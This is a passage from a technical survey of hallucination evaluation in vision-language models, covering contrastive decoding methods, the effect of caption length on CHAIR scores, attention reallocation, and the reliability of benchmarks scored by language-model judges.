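|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

For comparison, the model's typical margin on these questions is 3.16. VCD's shift is large, but it is almost the same for hallucinations and correct answers, and it nearly always makes the model more confident in a hallucination. ICD's average shift is in the right direction, but far too small to change many answers. SID's shift differs between the two groups, but it is towards "Yes" for both.

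The model's internal states contain the information that a selective correction would need. From layer 8 of 32, a simple classifier trained on these states could detect whether the object was present, and from layer 12 it could identify hallucinations. VCD's shift is close to zero up to layer 12 and peaks at layer 19, and later layers cancel most of it. The degraded runs still carry much of the information about whether the object is there, so subtracting them from the normal run removes that information.

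A result near 0.5 could also mean that the test is insensitive. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial "oracle" shift from the classifier's estimate of whether the object was present. It reached an AUC of 0.885, so the test can detect a selective method. They also added small amounts of selective shift to VCD's own shift and found that 0.15 was enough for the test to detect. VCD's average shift is 24 times larger than that, so the test is very unlikely to have missed a substantial selective effect.

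The last of these experiments omitted the degraded run and added the same constant to the margin on every question. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy over the three versions, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for VCD. Adding 0.84 amounts to answering "Yes" whenever its probability is above 30% instead of 50%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from questions wrongly labeled "Yes".

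Bendre and colleagues chose this constant on the test questions, so a fairer comparison uses each method's own average shift, which requires no tuning. Replacing VCD's individual shifts with their average of 1.23 raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48%. The same change raised SID's accuracy from 85.89% to 86.43% and lowered ICD's by 0.11 points. If VCD's shifts contained useful information about individual images, averaging them should have lowered accuracy.

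The AUC test covers only questions that the model answered "Yes". VCD mainly turns "No" into "Yes", and the AUC of 0.523 doesn't measure whether it picks the right "No" answers to change. This experiment applies the constant to all 9,000 questions, and VCD's individual shifts still do worse than their average.

### Noise in place of the contrast

Captions have no yes-rate, so a shift towards "Yes" can't explain an improvement in CHAIR. The choice between sampling and greedy decoding still can. Bendre and colleagues compared CHAIR-S on 500 COCO photographs for three models, where lower is better:

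| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding has the best score for every model. VCD and SID both include the constraint, so the second row shows the effect of removing the contrast. Removing it improves the score in five of the six comparisons, by up to 6.1 points. The exception is SID on LLaVA, where the difference of 1.6 points is well within sampling error for 500 captions. CHAIR scores vary widely between papers, but Yin and colleagues found the same order for LLaVA, with both methods doing worse than either greedy decoding or the constraint alone.

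Bendre and colleagues then replaced each method's contrastive adjustments with random noise. The noise had the same mean and standard deviation as the adjustments they had recorded for the ten most likely tokens at each step. Averaged over three runs, LLaVA's CHAIR-S was 57.2 with VCD and 51.4 with the matching noise. For SID, the scores were 51.8 and 51.5.

The noise that replaced VCD in this experiment had a standard deviation of only 0.38, which barely changes which tokens are most likely, and Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint. The experiment is therefore close to sampling with the constraint alone, which scored 53.4. It shows that VCD's adjustments made these captions worse, but not that random noise reduces hallucination.

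The claim that the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding also needs some qualifying for longer texts. Bendre and colleagues measured how much vocabulary two answers share, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For LLaVA, answers sampled without the constraint had an overlap of 0.34 with the greedy answers. The overlap rose to 0.41 with β at the usual 0.1, and reached 0.97 only with β at 1. At the usual setting, the constraint mainly removes unlikely words, and the sampled answers remain quite different from the greedy ones.

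### The case for SID and newer methods

The evidence against VCD is strong for the models these papers tested, but SID is better supported. In 2024, Huo and colleagues had already found that VCD and ICD depend on the constraint. Without it, VCD scored 83.3% and ICD 82.7% on the random version, below the 84.9% of plain sampling, while SID still scored 87.2%. In the layer analysis, SID had the highest AUC, and its accuracy over the 9,000 questions was 0.4 points above greedy decoding.

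SID also looks better in captions when judged by how much more it raises the logits of real objects than those of hallucinated ones. Bendre and colleagues counted how often each method raised or lowered these logits, and concluded that the methods usually moved both in the same direction. That count leaves out the size of the changes, which matters because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, SID raised the logits of real objects by 0.70 more than those of hallucinated ones on LLaVA, by 0.34 more on Qwen2.5-VL and by 0.66 more on InternVL3. For VCD and ICD, the difference was close to zero or slightly favored hallucinated objects.

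SID could therefore contain a real signal that its general push towards "Yes" obscures. The experiment with constants doesn't settle this, because Bendre and colleagues tuned the threshold for the unmodified model but not for SID. A fair test would involve tuning both thresholds on separate questions, or comparing the two methods at the same yes-rate. It would also need to measure whether SID adds something to the model's own confidence. Correct answers tend to be more confident than hallucinations, so a method that only exaggerates confidence would also have an AUC above 0.5.

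SID's original results are inconclusive. Huo and colleagues report that with greedy decoding SID raises adversarial accuracy from 79.3% to 83.3%, which would be a large gain if the baseline were sound. But Yin and colleagues got 83.6% from the same model with greedy decoding and no SID. The original SID figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Accuracy and F1 together imply that SID found about 1,370 of the 1,500 present objects on the random version but only about 1,180 on the adversarial one, although the questions about present objects are identical in both. The settings probably differed between the two tests.

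The most recent evidence partly supports the defenders of contrastive decoding. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models 2,000 COCO photographs and asked which one of five objects was visible, rotating the options so that each appeared in every position. A model can't gain from saying "Yes" in this format. They measured the contrast before applying any constraint, and included AvisC, a newer method whose degraded run keeps only the image tokens that attract unusually strong attention.

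| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Questions where the contrast favors the real object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, sampling | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD again failed to improve accuracy, and it did worse at higher strength. The other three methods improved accuracy by 6 to 12 points at the usual strength. SID corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, which explains why tripling its strength did harm. AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong. The methods ranked in the same order on photographs from two other collections.

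However, Chen and colleagues compared the methods only with sampling. A contrast that exaggerates the model's existing preferences would also favor the real object on most questions and improve with strength, so some or all of the gains could disappear in a comparison with greedy decoding. For example, in their POPE results with sampling, AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false "Yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0% of absent objects. They describe this as genuine suppression of hallucination. But Bendre and colleagues found that the same model, with greedy decoding and no contrast, recognized 76.7% of present objects and gave false "Yes" answers to 5.7% of absent ones.

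The ranking changes again for captions. On AMBER's description task, AvisC had hallucinations in 48.0% of responses, slightly more than the 46.4% for both plain sampling and VCD. ICD and SID reduced the rate to 40.2% and 39.0%. This comparison also lacks a greedy baseline.

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, which leaves another gap in the case against the methods. In the original papers, InstructBLIP's gains came from fewer hallucinations. On the random version of POPE, VCD reduced its false "Yes" answers from about 270 to 150, and Wang and colleagues reduced them to about 110 with ICD. Neither method made the model miss more objects. The baseline was sampling, so the constraint could explain part of this reduction, but a shift towards "Yes" could not. However, ICD lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on the five-option questions from 47.2% to 41.7%, even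 though ICD was designed for this kind of model.

The VCD, ICD and SID teams do not appear to have published a reply to either reanalysis. Some later work has adopted better baselines. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) compares its method with greedy decoding and reports both accuracy gains of up to 10.2% and how far the yes-rate is from 50%. A yes-rate closer to 50% is not evidence of fewer hallucinations, since a single constant can produce it too. The constant would be a useful baseline for such methods because it takes no extra compute and, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it beat all three methods that Bendre and colleagues tested.

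## Caption length and the CHAIR score

CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image. It depends on how many objects each caption names as well as how often the model gets an object wrong, so a model can lower its score by naming fewer objects.

### Naming fewer objects

Suppose a model gets one object in ten wrong, and its mistakes on different objects are independent. A caption that names k objects is free of errors with probability 0.9^k, so

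CHAIR-S = 1 − 0.9^k.

If each photograph contains eight objects, this is what happens when the model names three objects per caption instead of six:

| | Six objects named | Three objects named |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-I | 10% | 10% |
| CHAIR-S | 46.9% | 27.1% |
| Real objects found, out of eight | 5.4 | 2.7 |

CHAIR-S falls by almost 20 points, although the model recognizes objects no better and finds only half as many. Even naming five objects instead of six lowers CHAIR-S by 5.9 points.

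CHAIR-I stays the same here because every object mentioned is equally likely to be hallucinated. In practice, models make more mistakes later in a caption, so shorter captions lower CHAIR-I too. In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) had twelve models describe 256 COCO photographs in response to 25 instructions. Both CHAIR scores rose with average caption length for every model. Their fitted line for InstructBLIP gives a CHAIR-I of 2.4% at 20 words and 10.6% at 80.

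### Token limits, prompts and photographs

The simplest way to shorten captions is to cut them off. The evaluation of OPERA, a form of beam search that penalizes some candidates and sometimes backtracks, gives separate CHAIR-S scores for limits of 64 and 512 tokens. Each cell shows greedy decoding first and OPERA second:

| Model | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.6 → 14.2 | 45.0 → 44.6 |
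| InstructBLIP | 30.0 → 16.6 | 58.8 → 46.4 |
| Shikra | 22.0 → 14.2 | 55.8 → 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.2 → 22.6 | 31.8 → 26.2 |

The token limit changes both the baseline and the size of the gain. On LLaVA, OPERA beats greedy decoding by 6.4 points at 64 tokens but by only 0.4 at 512. On Shikra, its lead is much larger at 512 than at 64.

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, measured the effect in smaller steps. On 400 photographs, unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR-S of 28.0 with a limit of 64 tokens, 36.5 with 80 and 51.3 with 128. Under greedy decoding, the 64-token caption is the beginning of the 128-token one, so the whole increase comes from text that the lower limit cuts off.

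Prompts also affect caption length, often unpredictably. All 25 of Wei and colleagues' instructions asked for a description of the image, but InstructBLIP's average caption ranged from 11 to 100 words depending on the instruction. In response to one instruction, MiniGPT-4 wrote 11 words and Gemini-Pro-Vision wrote 97, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair.

When CHAIR-S is near 50% on 500 captions, the choice of photographs adds a standard error of about 2.2 points. This affects comparisons between papers more than comparisons within a paper, because most papers draw their own 500 photographs.

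The score also depends on which words CHAIR's word list covers. CHAIR doesn't count an invented lamp or curtain as a hallucination, because neither is among the 80 COCO categories. A method could therefore improve the score by steering the model towards objects that CHAIR doesn't count, or towards vaguer words missing from its synonym list.

### Scores of 21.6 and 50.0

The two reanalyses of contrastive decoding show how much these settings can change a score. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and no mitigation method, Yin and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 21.6, while Bendre and colleagues report 50.0. This gap is far larger than the gains either paper set out to check.

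Bendre and colleagues used 500 COCO photographs, the prompt "Describe this image in detail." and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Yin and colleagues don't give the prompt, the number of photographs or the token limit for their CHAIR test. They also don't name the model in their table, although LLaVA-1.5-7B is the most likely of the three they studied. One of their other scores, 24.9, cannot come from a single set of 500 captions, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.2.

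The choice of photographs can't explain the 28.4-point gap. If both papers used 500 photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points. Bendre and colleagues' higher limit isn't the cause either, since LLaVA's captions usually end long before 512 tokens. Other greedy baselines with a limit of 512 score close to their baseline, at 45.0 in the OPERA evaluation and 52.6 in Jeong and colleagues' paper.

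Yin and colleagues' scores are much closer to OPERA's results at 64 tokens. They report a CHAIR-S of 21.6 and a CHAIR-I of 7.2, compared with 20.6 and 6.2 in the OPERA evaluation. A limit of about 64 tokens is therefore the most likely explanation, but a prompt that produces short captions would have much the same effect, and the published settings don't show which it was.

Greedy decoding beats VCD and SID within each paper, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine that shared conclusion. But researchers can't safely copy a baseline from another paper. Someone who took 50.0 as the baseline and tested an ineffective method at 64 tokens would appear to have more than halved hallucination.

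### Fewer errors and fewer objects

One safeguard is to report CHAIR alongside object recall, the share of the objects in a photograph that the caption mentions. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports both for six methods that need no retraining. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, CAAC and AGLA adjust how the model attends to the image, and CEI and AFTER edit the model's internal states. The table gives CHAIR-S followed by recall on 500 COCO photographs, with captions limited to 512 tokens.

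| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, greedy | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

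Settings with fewer hallucinations tend to have lower recall. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression" and report a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIR-S and recall. That figure is based on seven points from LLaVA-NeXT alone, so its 95% interval is wide, from about zero to 0.96. The same calculation gives higher correlations for the other two models, 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP, which strengthens the evidence.

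Captions can mention fewer objects without getting shorter. On InstructBLIP, CEI lowered recall by 6.5 points while the average caption stayed at about 103 tokens. On LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER had the lowest CHAIR-S and the longest captions, at 216 tokens compared with 173 for the unmodified model. Recall fell in both cases, but a paper that reported only caption length would not show this.

Fazli and colleagues report that only CAAC and CEI, both their own methods, reduced hallucination while preserving recall. This result holds only for LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, recall fell by 5.2 points with CAAC and by 11.0 with CEI. They also conclude that no method both lowered error and raised recall. CAAC technically did so on LLaVA-NeXT, but it raised recall by a meaningless 0.1 points. Another possible exception is in an appendix. On AMBER, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 30.3%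 and raised the share of objects mentioned from 48.7% to 51.4%.

A method that lowers recall can still be useful, since a user may prefer a shorter caption with fewer mistakes. F1, which combines recall with precision (one minus CHAIR-I), shows that some methods make a better trade than others. On LLaVA-1.5, CEI has the lowest CHAIR-S but reduces F1 from 82.3% to 78.0%. AFTER lowers CHAIR-S by seven points and leaves F1 almost unchanged, at 82.5%.

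Fazli and colleagues also tested whether the methods help with other visual tasks. They used MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen to require the image, with 250 in each of six categories. No method raised overall accuracy on more than one of the three models. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model.

Many of the changes are too small or too noisy to interpret. Overall accuracy was between 28% and 35%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points. The clearest declines were on InstructBLIP, from 32.0% to 28.5% with VCD and 28.3% with CEI. On LLaVA-1.5, AGLA raised accuracy by 6.4 points in mathematics and lowered it by 10.4 in science and technology. But the unmodified model scored only 19.6% in mathematics, which is worse than guessing, so that gain is probably due more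 to chance than to better ability. The results show no sign of a general improvement in vision, but they are only weak evidence that the methods do widespread damage.

### A method that halves caption length

Sandhu and colleagues tried to separate a real gain from the effect of shorter captions. They looked for attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens, that attend less to the image when LLaVA-1.5-7B names an absent object. They then disabled candidate heads one at a time and selected the 32 out of 1,024 that most affected the probability of hallucinated words.

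The method has two parts. The first retrains only the selected heads so that the model prefers human-written COCO captions over its own hallucinated ones. The human captions are short, so this also teaches the model to write less. The second is a controller that lowers the scores of object words whenever those heads attend too little to the image.

On 400 photographs, the combined method lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0 to 23.0 and CHAIR-I from 15.6 to 9.6. It also cut the average caption by about half, from 61.1 words to 29.6, while recall fell by only a tenth, from 78% to 70%. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 81% to 79%.

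With both versions limited to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S still fell from 28.0 for the baseline to 21.5 for the method, or from 112 faulty captions to 86. Sandhu and colleagues give no confidence interval for their method at this limit. Treating the two sets of captions as independent gives p = 0.03, and a paired test would probably give stronger evidence. The gain therefore doesn't come entirely from the baseline running on to a higher token limit. But the captions still differed in length. As Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge, the method's averaged 27.9 words and the baseline's 49.5.

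Comparing captions across token limits brings their lengths closer together. At 128 tokens, the method's captions averaged 43.7 words and its CHAIR-S was again 21.5. At 64 tokens, the baseline's captions averaged 49.5 words and its score was 28.0. Between the 64- and 80-token limits, the baseline's score rises by about 0.75 points per word, and extrapolating that rate down to 43.7 words gives a score of roughly 24. The method's remaining advantage of two or three points is within sampling error.

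Raising the limit from 80 to 128 tokens lengthened the method's captions by 14 words, but its CHAIR-S fell from 23.0 to 21.5. With greedy decoding, a higher limit can only add text to the end of a caption, so the score should stay the same or rise. The runs probably differed in something besides the limit.

The controller alone matches the baseline's caption length more closely, at 62.1 words against 61.1, and it lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0 to 31.0 (p = 0.03). At 64 and 128 tokens, however, the gains were only 1.3 and 2.0 points. The controller also penalizes words from a list of COCO objects, the same kind of list that CHAIR uses, so the model may have replaced some of those words with hallucinations that CHAIR can't detect.

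Another control applied the same retraining to randomly chosen heads. On 200 photographs, CHAIR-S was 40.0 with the random heads, no better than the baseline, and 10.0 with the selected heads. The choice of heads therefore matters, but the selected heads may partly control how much the model writes, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better use of the image.

### AttnReal at equal F1

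Matching F1 instead of length gives stronger evidence of a real gain. In *Attention Reallocation*, Tu, Ye and colleagues (2025) observed that as a caption grows, the model attends more to the words it has already written and less to the image. Their method, AttnReal, finds earlier output tokens that receive more than the average amount of attention, reduces that attention by a chosen factor, and spreads the difference evenly over the image tokens.

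The factor controls the trade-off between caution and detail. Tu and colleagues therefore compared AttnReal with other methods at two settings, one where its CHAIR score was similar to the best rival's and one where its F1 was similar. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on 500 photographs. PAI is an earlier method that strengthens attention to the image. The last column is the recall implied by F1 and CHAIR-I.

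| | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.0 | 14.3 | 77.1 | 70% |
| PAI | 29.6 | 7.3 | 76.0 | 64% |
| AttnReal, CHAIR matched | 30.6 | 7.0 | 78.3 | 68% |
| AttnReal, F1 matched | 23.0 | 5.3 | 77.3 | 65% |

AttnReal halves CHAIR-S while keeping F1 nearly the same as the unmodified model's. Its captions mention fewer real objects, but higher precision offsets the lower recall in F1. A 24-point drop in CHAIR-S is well worth losing about five points of recall, and the milder setting loses less recall and improves F1.

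Tu and colleagues chose the strength by looking at the reported scores, which slightly favors their method. That can hardly explain a 24-point difference, and they found similar trade-offs on two more samples of photographs. The method also helped a newer model, Qwen2-VL, lowering CHAIR-S from 30.0 to 21.0 while F1 stayed at 77.1.

AMBER supports the result with a direct measure of coverage. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, AttnReal lowered the share of responses with a hallucination from 28.9% to 19.2%, while the share of real objects mentioned stayed at about 51%. Fazli and colleagues looked for this combination in other methods and almost never found it. On MiniGPT-4, however, coverage fell from 62.6% to 56.7%. Fazli and colleagues didn't test AttnReal, so these results still need an independent check.

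### Adjusting scores for length

Wei and colleagues propose comparing models at the same caption length. Their framework, LeHaCE, runs each model with several prompts, records the average length and CHAIR score for each prompt, and fits a straight line:

CHAIR at length L = α + βL

The line gives an estimated score at any length, and the slope β is how quickly hallucination increases as captions get longer. Across the twelve models, the correlation between average length and CHAIR-S was at least 0.91. The table gives the estimated CHAIR-S on COCO photographs for four of the models.

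| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Increase per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 37.5 | 0.53 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 8.2 | 21.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 0.67 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA | 14.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 0.29 |

The models' ranking depends on caption length. InstructBLIP ranks first of the twelve at 20 words and seventh at 80, while LLaVA rises from eleventh to fourth. Their scores cross at about 57 words, so a researcher could make either model look better by choosing a prompt that produces shorter or longer captions.

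LeHaCE also makes scores more repeatable. When Wei and colleagues evaluated InstructBLIP with different sets of five prompts, the standard deviation of its average CHAIR-S was 50% of the mean. Adjusting for length reduced this to 11%. The method can't be used with only one prompt, and it needs at least four or five because a line fitted to three is often unstable. It can also extrapolate too far. Lynx, another of the models, never averaged fewer than 35 words, so its score at 20 words is estimated entirely from longer captions.

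Wei and colleagues compared models, but their approach could also test a mitigation method. If the method only shortened captions, its scores would lie on the unmodified model's line, whereas a real improvement would put them below it.

Wei and colleagues concluded that prompts affect hallucination only through the length of the caption. Later work questions whether length itself is the cause. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate late in a caption because they run out of things they can recognize but still try to write a complete description. They tested this with three models and 500 COCO photographs. Cropping each photograph to about a third of its area made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. So did putting two sentences of description in the prompt and asking for other details.

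Zheng and colleagues measured where in a response errors occur, not how many occur at a given length, so their results don't directly contradict the fitted lines. But they suggest that a line fitted with one kind of photograph or prompt may not hold for another. For example, a model has plenty to describe in forty words about a crowded street but may have to guess to write as much about a bare wall.

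Word count is also an imperfect measure of a caption's risk of including a hallucinated object. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, LLaVA with AttnReal describes the same two parked bicycles in two consecutive sentences, which adds length but no new object. Comparing captions by the number of different objects they name would avoid this problem and match more closely how CHAIR-S is calculated.

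## Benchmarks scored by a language model

CHAIR can check a caption with a word list because it looks for only 80 kinds of object. An open-ended answer can be wrong in many other ways, so several benchmarks have a language model judge the answers. The judge also makes mistakes, and a change in those mistakes can look like a change in hallucination.

### How MMHal-Bench scores an answer

When Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench in 2023, the public version of GPT-4 accepted only text. Their judge therefore works from a written description of the image. For each of the 96 answers, it receives a prompt containing:

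- a definition of hallucination and five worked examples
- a list of things in the image, taken from the labels of the OpenImages collection
- the question, a human-written answer and the model's answer
- an instruction to write a short explanation and then choose a rating.

The rating combines two judgments, whether the answer contains a hallucination and how informative it is:

| | Very informative, with good analysis | Very informative | Somewhat informative | Not informative |
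|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hallucination | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, but the bread has no jam. An answer of "Yes" should score at most 2, however much the model adds about the rest of the picture, while a vague reply with no false claims should score at least 3. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can therefore score well.

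Papers report the average rating, the share of answers rated below 3 (the hallucination rate), or both. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA with reinforcement learning on human preferences, which raised the average rating from 1.76 to 2.05 for the 7B model and from 2.43 to 2.53 for the 13B model. But the hallucination rate rose from 67% to 68% for the 7B model and from 55% to 57% for the 13B model, a difference of one or two answers each. The higher averages must therefore come from more informative answers, not from fewer hallucinations.

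The choice of questions also affects comparisons. Sun and colleagues designed the questions to make one model, the original 13B LLaVA, hallucinate. In their results, its average rating is 1.11, below the 1.55 of the smaller 7B version. Almost any modification of the 13B model therefore has an advantage over the original. The modified version has little room to do worse on questions the original was known to fail, and some of its changed answers will be right by chance.

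Sun and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on two models' answers with human verdicts and found 94% agreement. That figure doesn't show whether the judge tends to flag good answers wrongly or to miss hallucinations. The judge found hallucinations in 84% of one model's answers and 61% of the other's, or about 140 of 192 in total. If the check covered all 192 answers, the judge and the humans disagreed on about 12. If those were all good answers that the judge had marked as hallucinated, it would have wrongly flagged 12 of 64 good answers, or 19%. That error rate would matter more for newer models, which give more good answers.

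### Letting the judge see the image

A text-only judge cannot confirm a correct detail that is missing from both the list and the human answer. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, found that the judge sometimes marked entirely correct answers as hallucinated because they contained more detail than the reference. They kept the questions and the prompt but switched to GPT-4o, which could look at the image. In a comparison with human reviewers, they found that GPT-4o's scores reflected real hallucinations better than the text-only judge's scores did.

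They scored LLaVA-1.6-7B with both judges before and after several kinds of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These are some of the average ratings:

| Training | Text-only judge | Judge with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| Pairs prepared in advance | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Pairs generated during training | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| A mixture of both | 2.83 | 3.10 |

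The mixture made the model 0.12 points worse according to the text-only judge. According to the judge that also saw the image, it made the model 0.35 points better and was the best of the three. Of the nine trained versions of this model in Amirloo and colleagues' main results, three beat the untrained model with the text-only judge, and eight did with the judge that saw the image.

Much of this reversal comes from the untrained model's rating, which fell by 0.20 points between the two judges, while the average of the nine trained versions rose by 0.07. All nine comparisons use this rating as their baseline, so chance error in it would affect all of them. The experiment also changed both the judge model and its access to the image, so it can't separate their effects.

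Fixed answer keys also contain errors. The same team examined 100 answers that POPE had marked as wrong and found that up to 20% of the labels were incorrect or disputable.

### Reliability and validity

In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied methods from psychological testing to hallucination benchmarks. They ran 20 versions of nine vision-language models on each benchmark, using GPT-4o as the judge where the benchmark needed one. They repeated the test with new random seeds and again with reworded questions, and had people check a sample of the answers for hallucinations. The table gives the correlation between the original scores and each of the three sets of results, where 1 is perfect agreement.

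| Benchmark | Scoring | New seeds | Reworded questions | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER questions | Yes/no accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER descriptions | CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| MMHal-Bench | Judge's rating | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Judge's rating | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Judge's count of errors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

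MMHal-Bench had the lowest correlation between repeated runs, at 0.88. These models differed widely in quality, which makes it easier to put them in the same order twice, so this correlation does not show that small differences between scores are reliable. In the standard theory of test scores, the error in one score is √(1 − r) times the standard deviation among models, where r is the correlation between repeats. Here that factor is 0.34. The standard deviation among the 11 models in Sun and colleagues' results is 0.40 points, so with a similar spread the error would be about 0.14 points for one score and 0.19 points for the difference between two scores. This is nearly twice the 0.10-point gain that Sun and colleagues report for their 13B model.

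Some of this error comes from the answers rather than the judge, because new seeds can change the answers too. For example, the scores for AMBER's descriptions have a correlation of only 0.94, even though a program assigns them.

The low figures for POPE and AMBER in the column for reworded questions come from a much harsher test than the one used for MMHal-Bench. Yan and colleagues turned the yes/no questions in POPE and AMBER into negative ones with the opposite answer, but only replaced words with synonyms in MMHal-Bench. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79% to 50% because it answered "No" to nearly all the negative questions. This shows that some older models handled negation badly and strongly preferred one answer, not that MMHal-Bench is the more robust test.

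The comparison with people is more worrying for MMHal-Bench, where a correlation of 0.75 means that the human results account for only 57% of the variation in the judge's scores. Sun and colleagues found 94% agreement, but the two results are compatible because they compared verdicts on individual answers from two models. The average rating also rises with informativeness, which the human check in this study did not measure.

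In HQH, Yan and colleagues' own benchmark, the judge decides whether the main answer matches the reference and then counts any additional claims that contradict the image, rather than choosing a rating. The high correlations suggest that judges do better with narrow factual questions than with a general scale. But Yan and colleagues also removed faulty questions from HQH by hand, so the scoring method may not be the only reason for the high correlations.

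### Running the same judge again

Papers often report gains scored by a language model as single figures. For example, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the correctness of answers from 0 to 10. LLaVA-1.5's rating rose from 4.9 to 5.5 with VCD and to 6.2 with SHIELD. The main results include no intervals or repeated gradings, so readers can't tell how much the ratings would change if GPT-4o graded the same answers again.

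Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent such changes. Guan and colleagues averaged three rounds of grading on HallusionBench for this reason. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) has the most detailed measurements, which cover three general chat benchmarks: Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. None of them measures hallucination, but their judges work in a similar way. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. On MT-Bench, it rates each answer from 1 to 10.

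Ayyagari collected one set of answers from ten models and had four judges each grade it ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate is the chance that two of a judge's ten runs give different verdicts on the same comparison. On MT-Bench, the verdict is either that one of two models answered a question better or that they tied.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
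| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

These averages combine many stable verdicts with a few unstable ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's principal judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which makes the overall flip rate 4.94% (12.5% × 39.6%). A comparison's flip rate is 20% if one run differs from the other nine, and 56% if the runs split evenly. An average near 40% means many of the unstable verdicts were split almost evenly.

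Haiku's stability may be partly an artifact of caching. Ayyagari used one cloud platform and did not turn off caching, so the platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of a new one. This would lower the measured flip rates, and may have affected some judges more than others.

The flip rate can be converted into an error for a hallucination rate. Suppose a judge calls a particular answer hallucinated with probability p. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which is half as much. If the average flip rate is f and the judge's errors on different answers are independent, the standard deviation of the hallucination rate over repeated gradings of n answers is

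SD = √(f / 2n).

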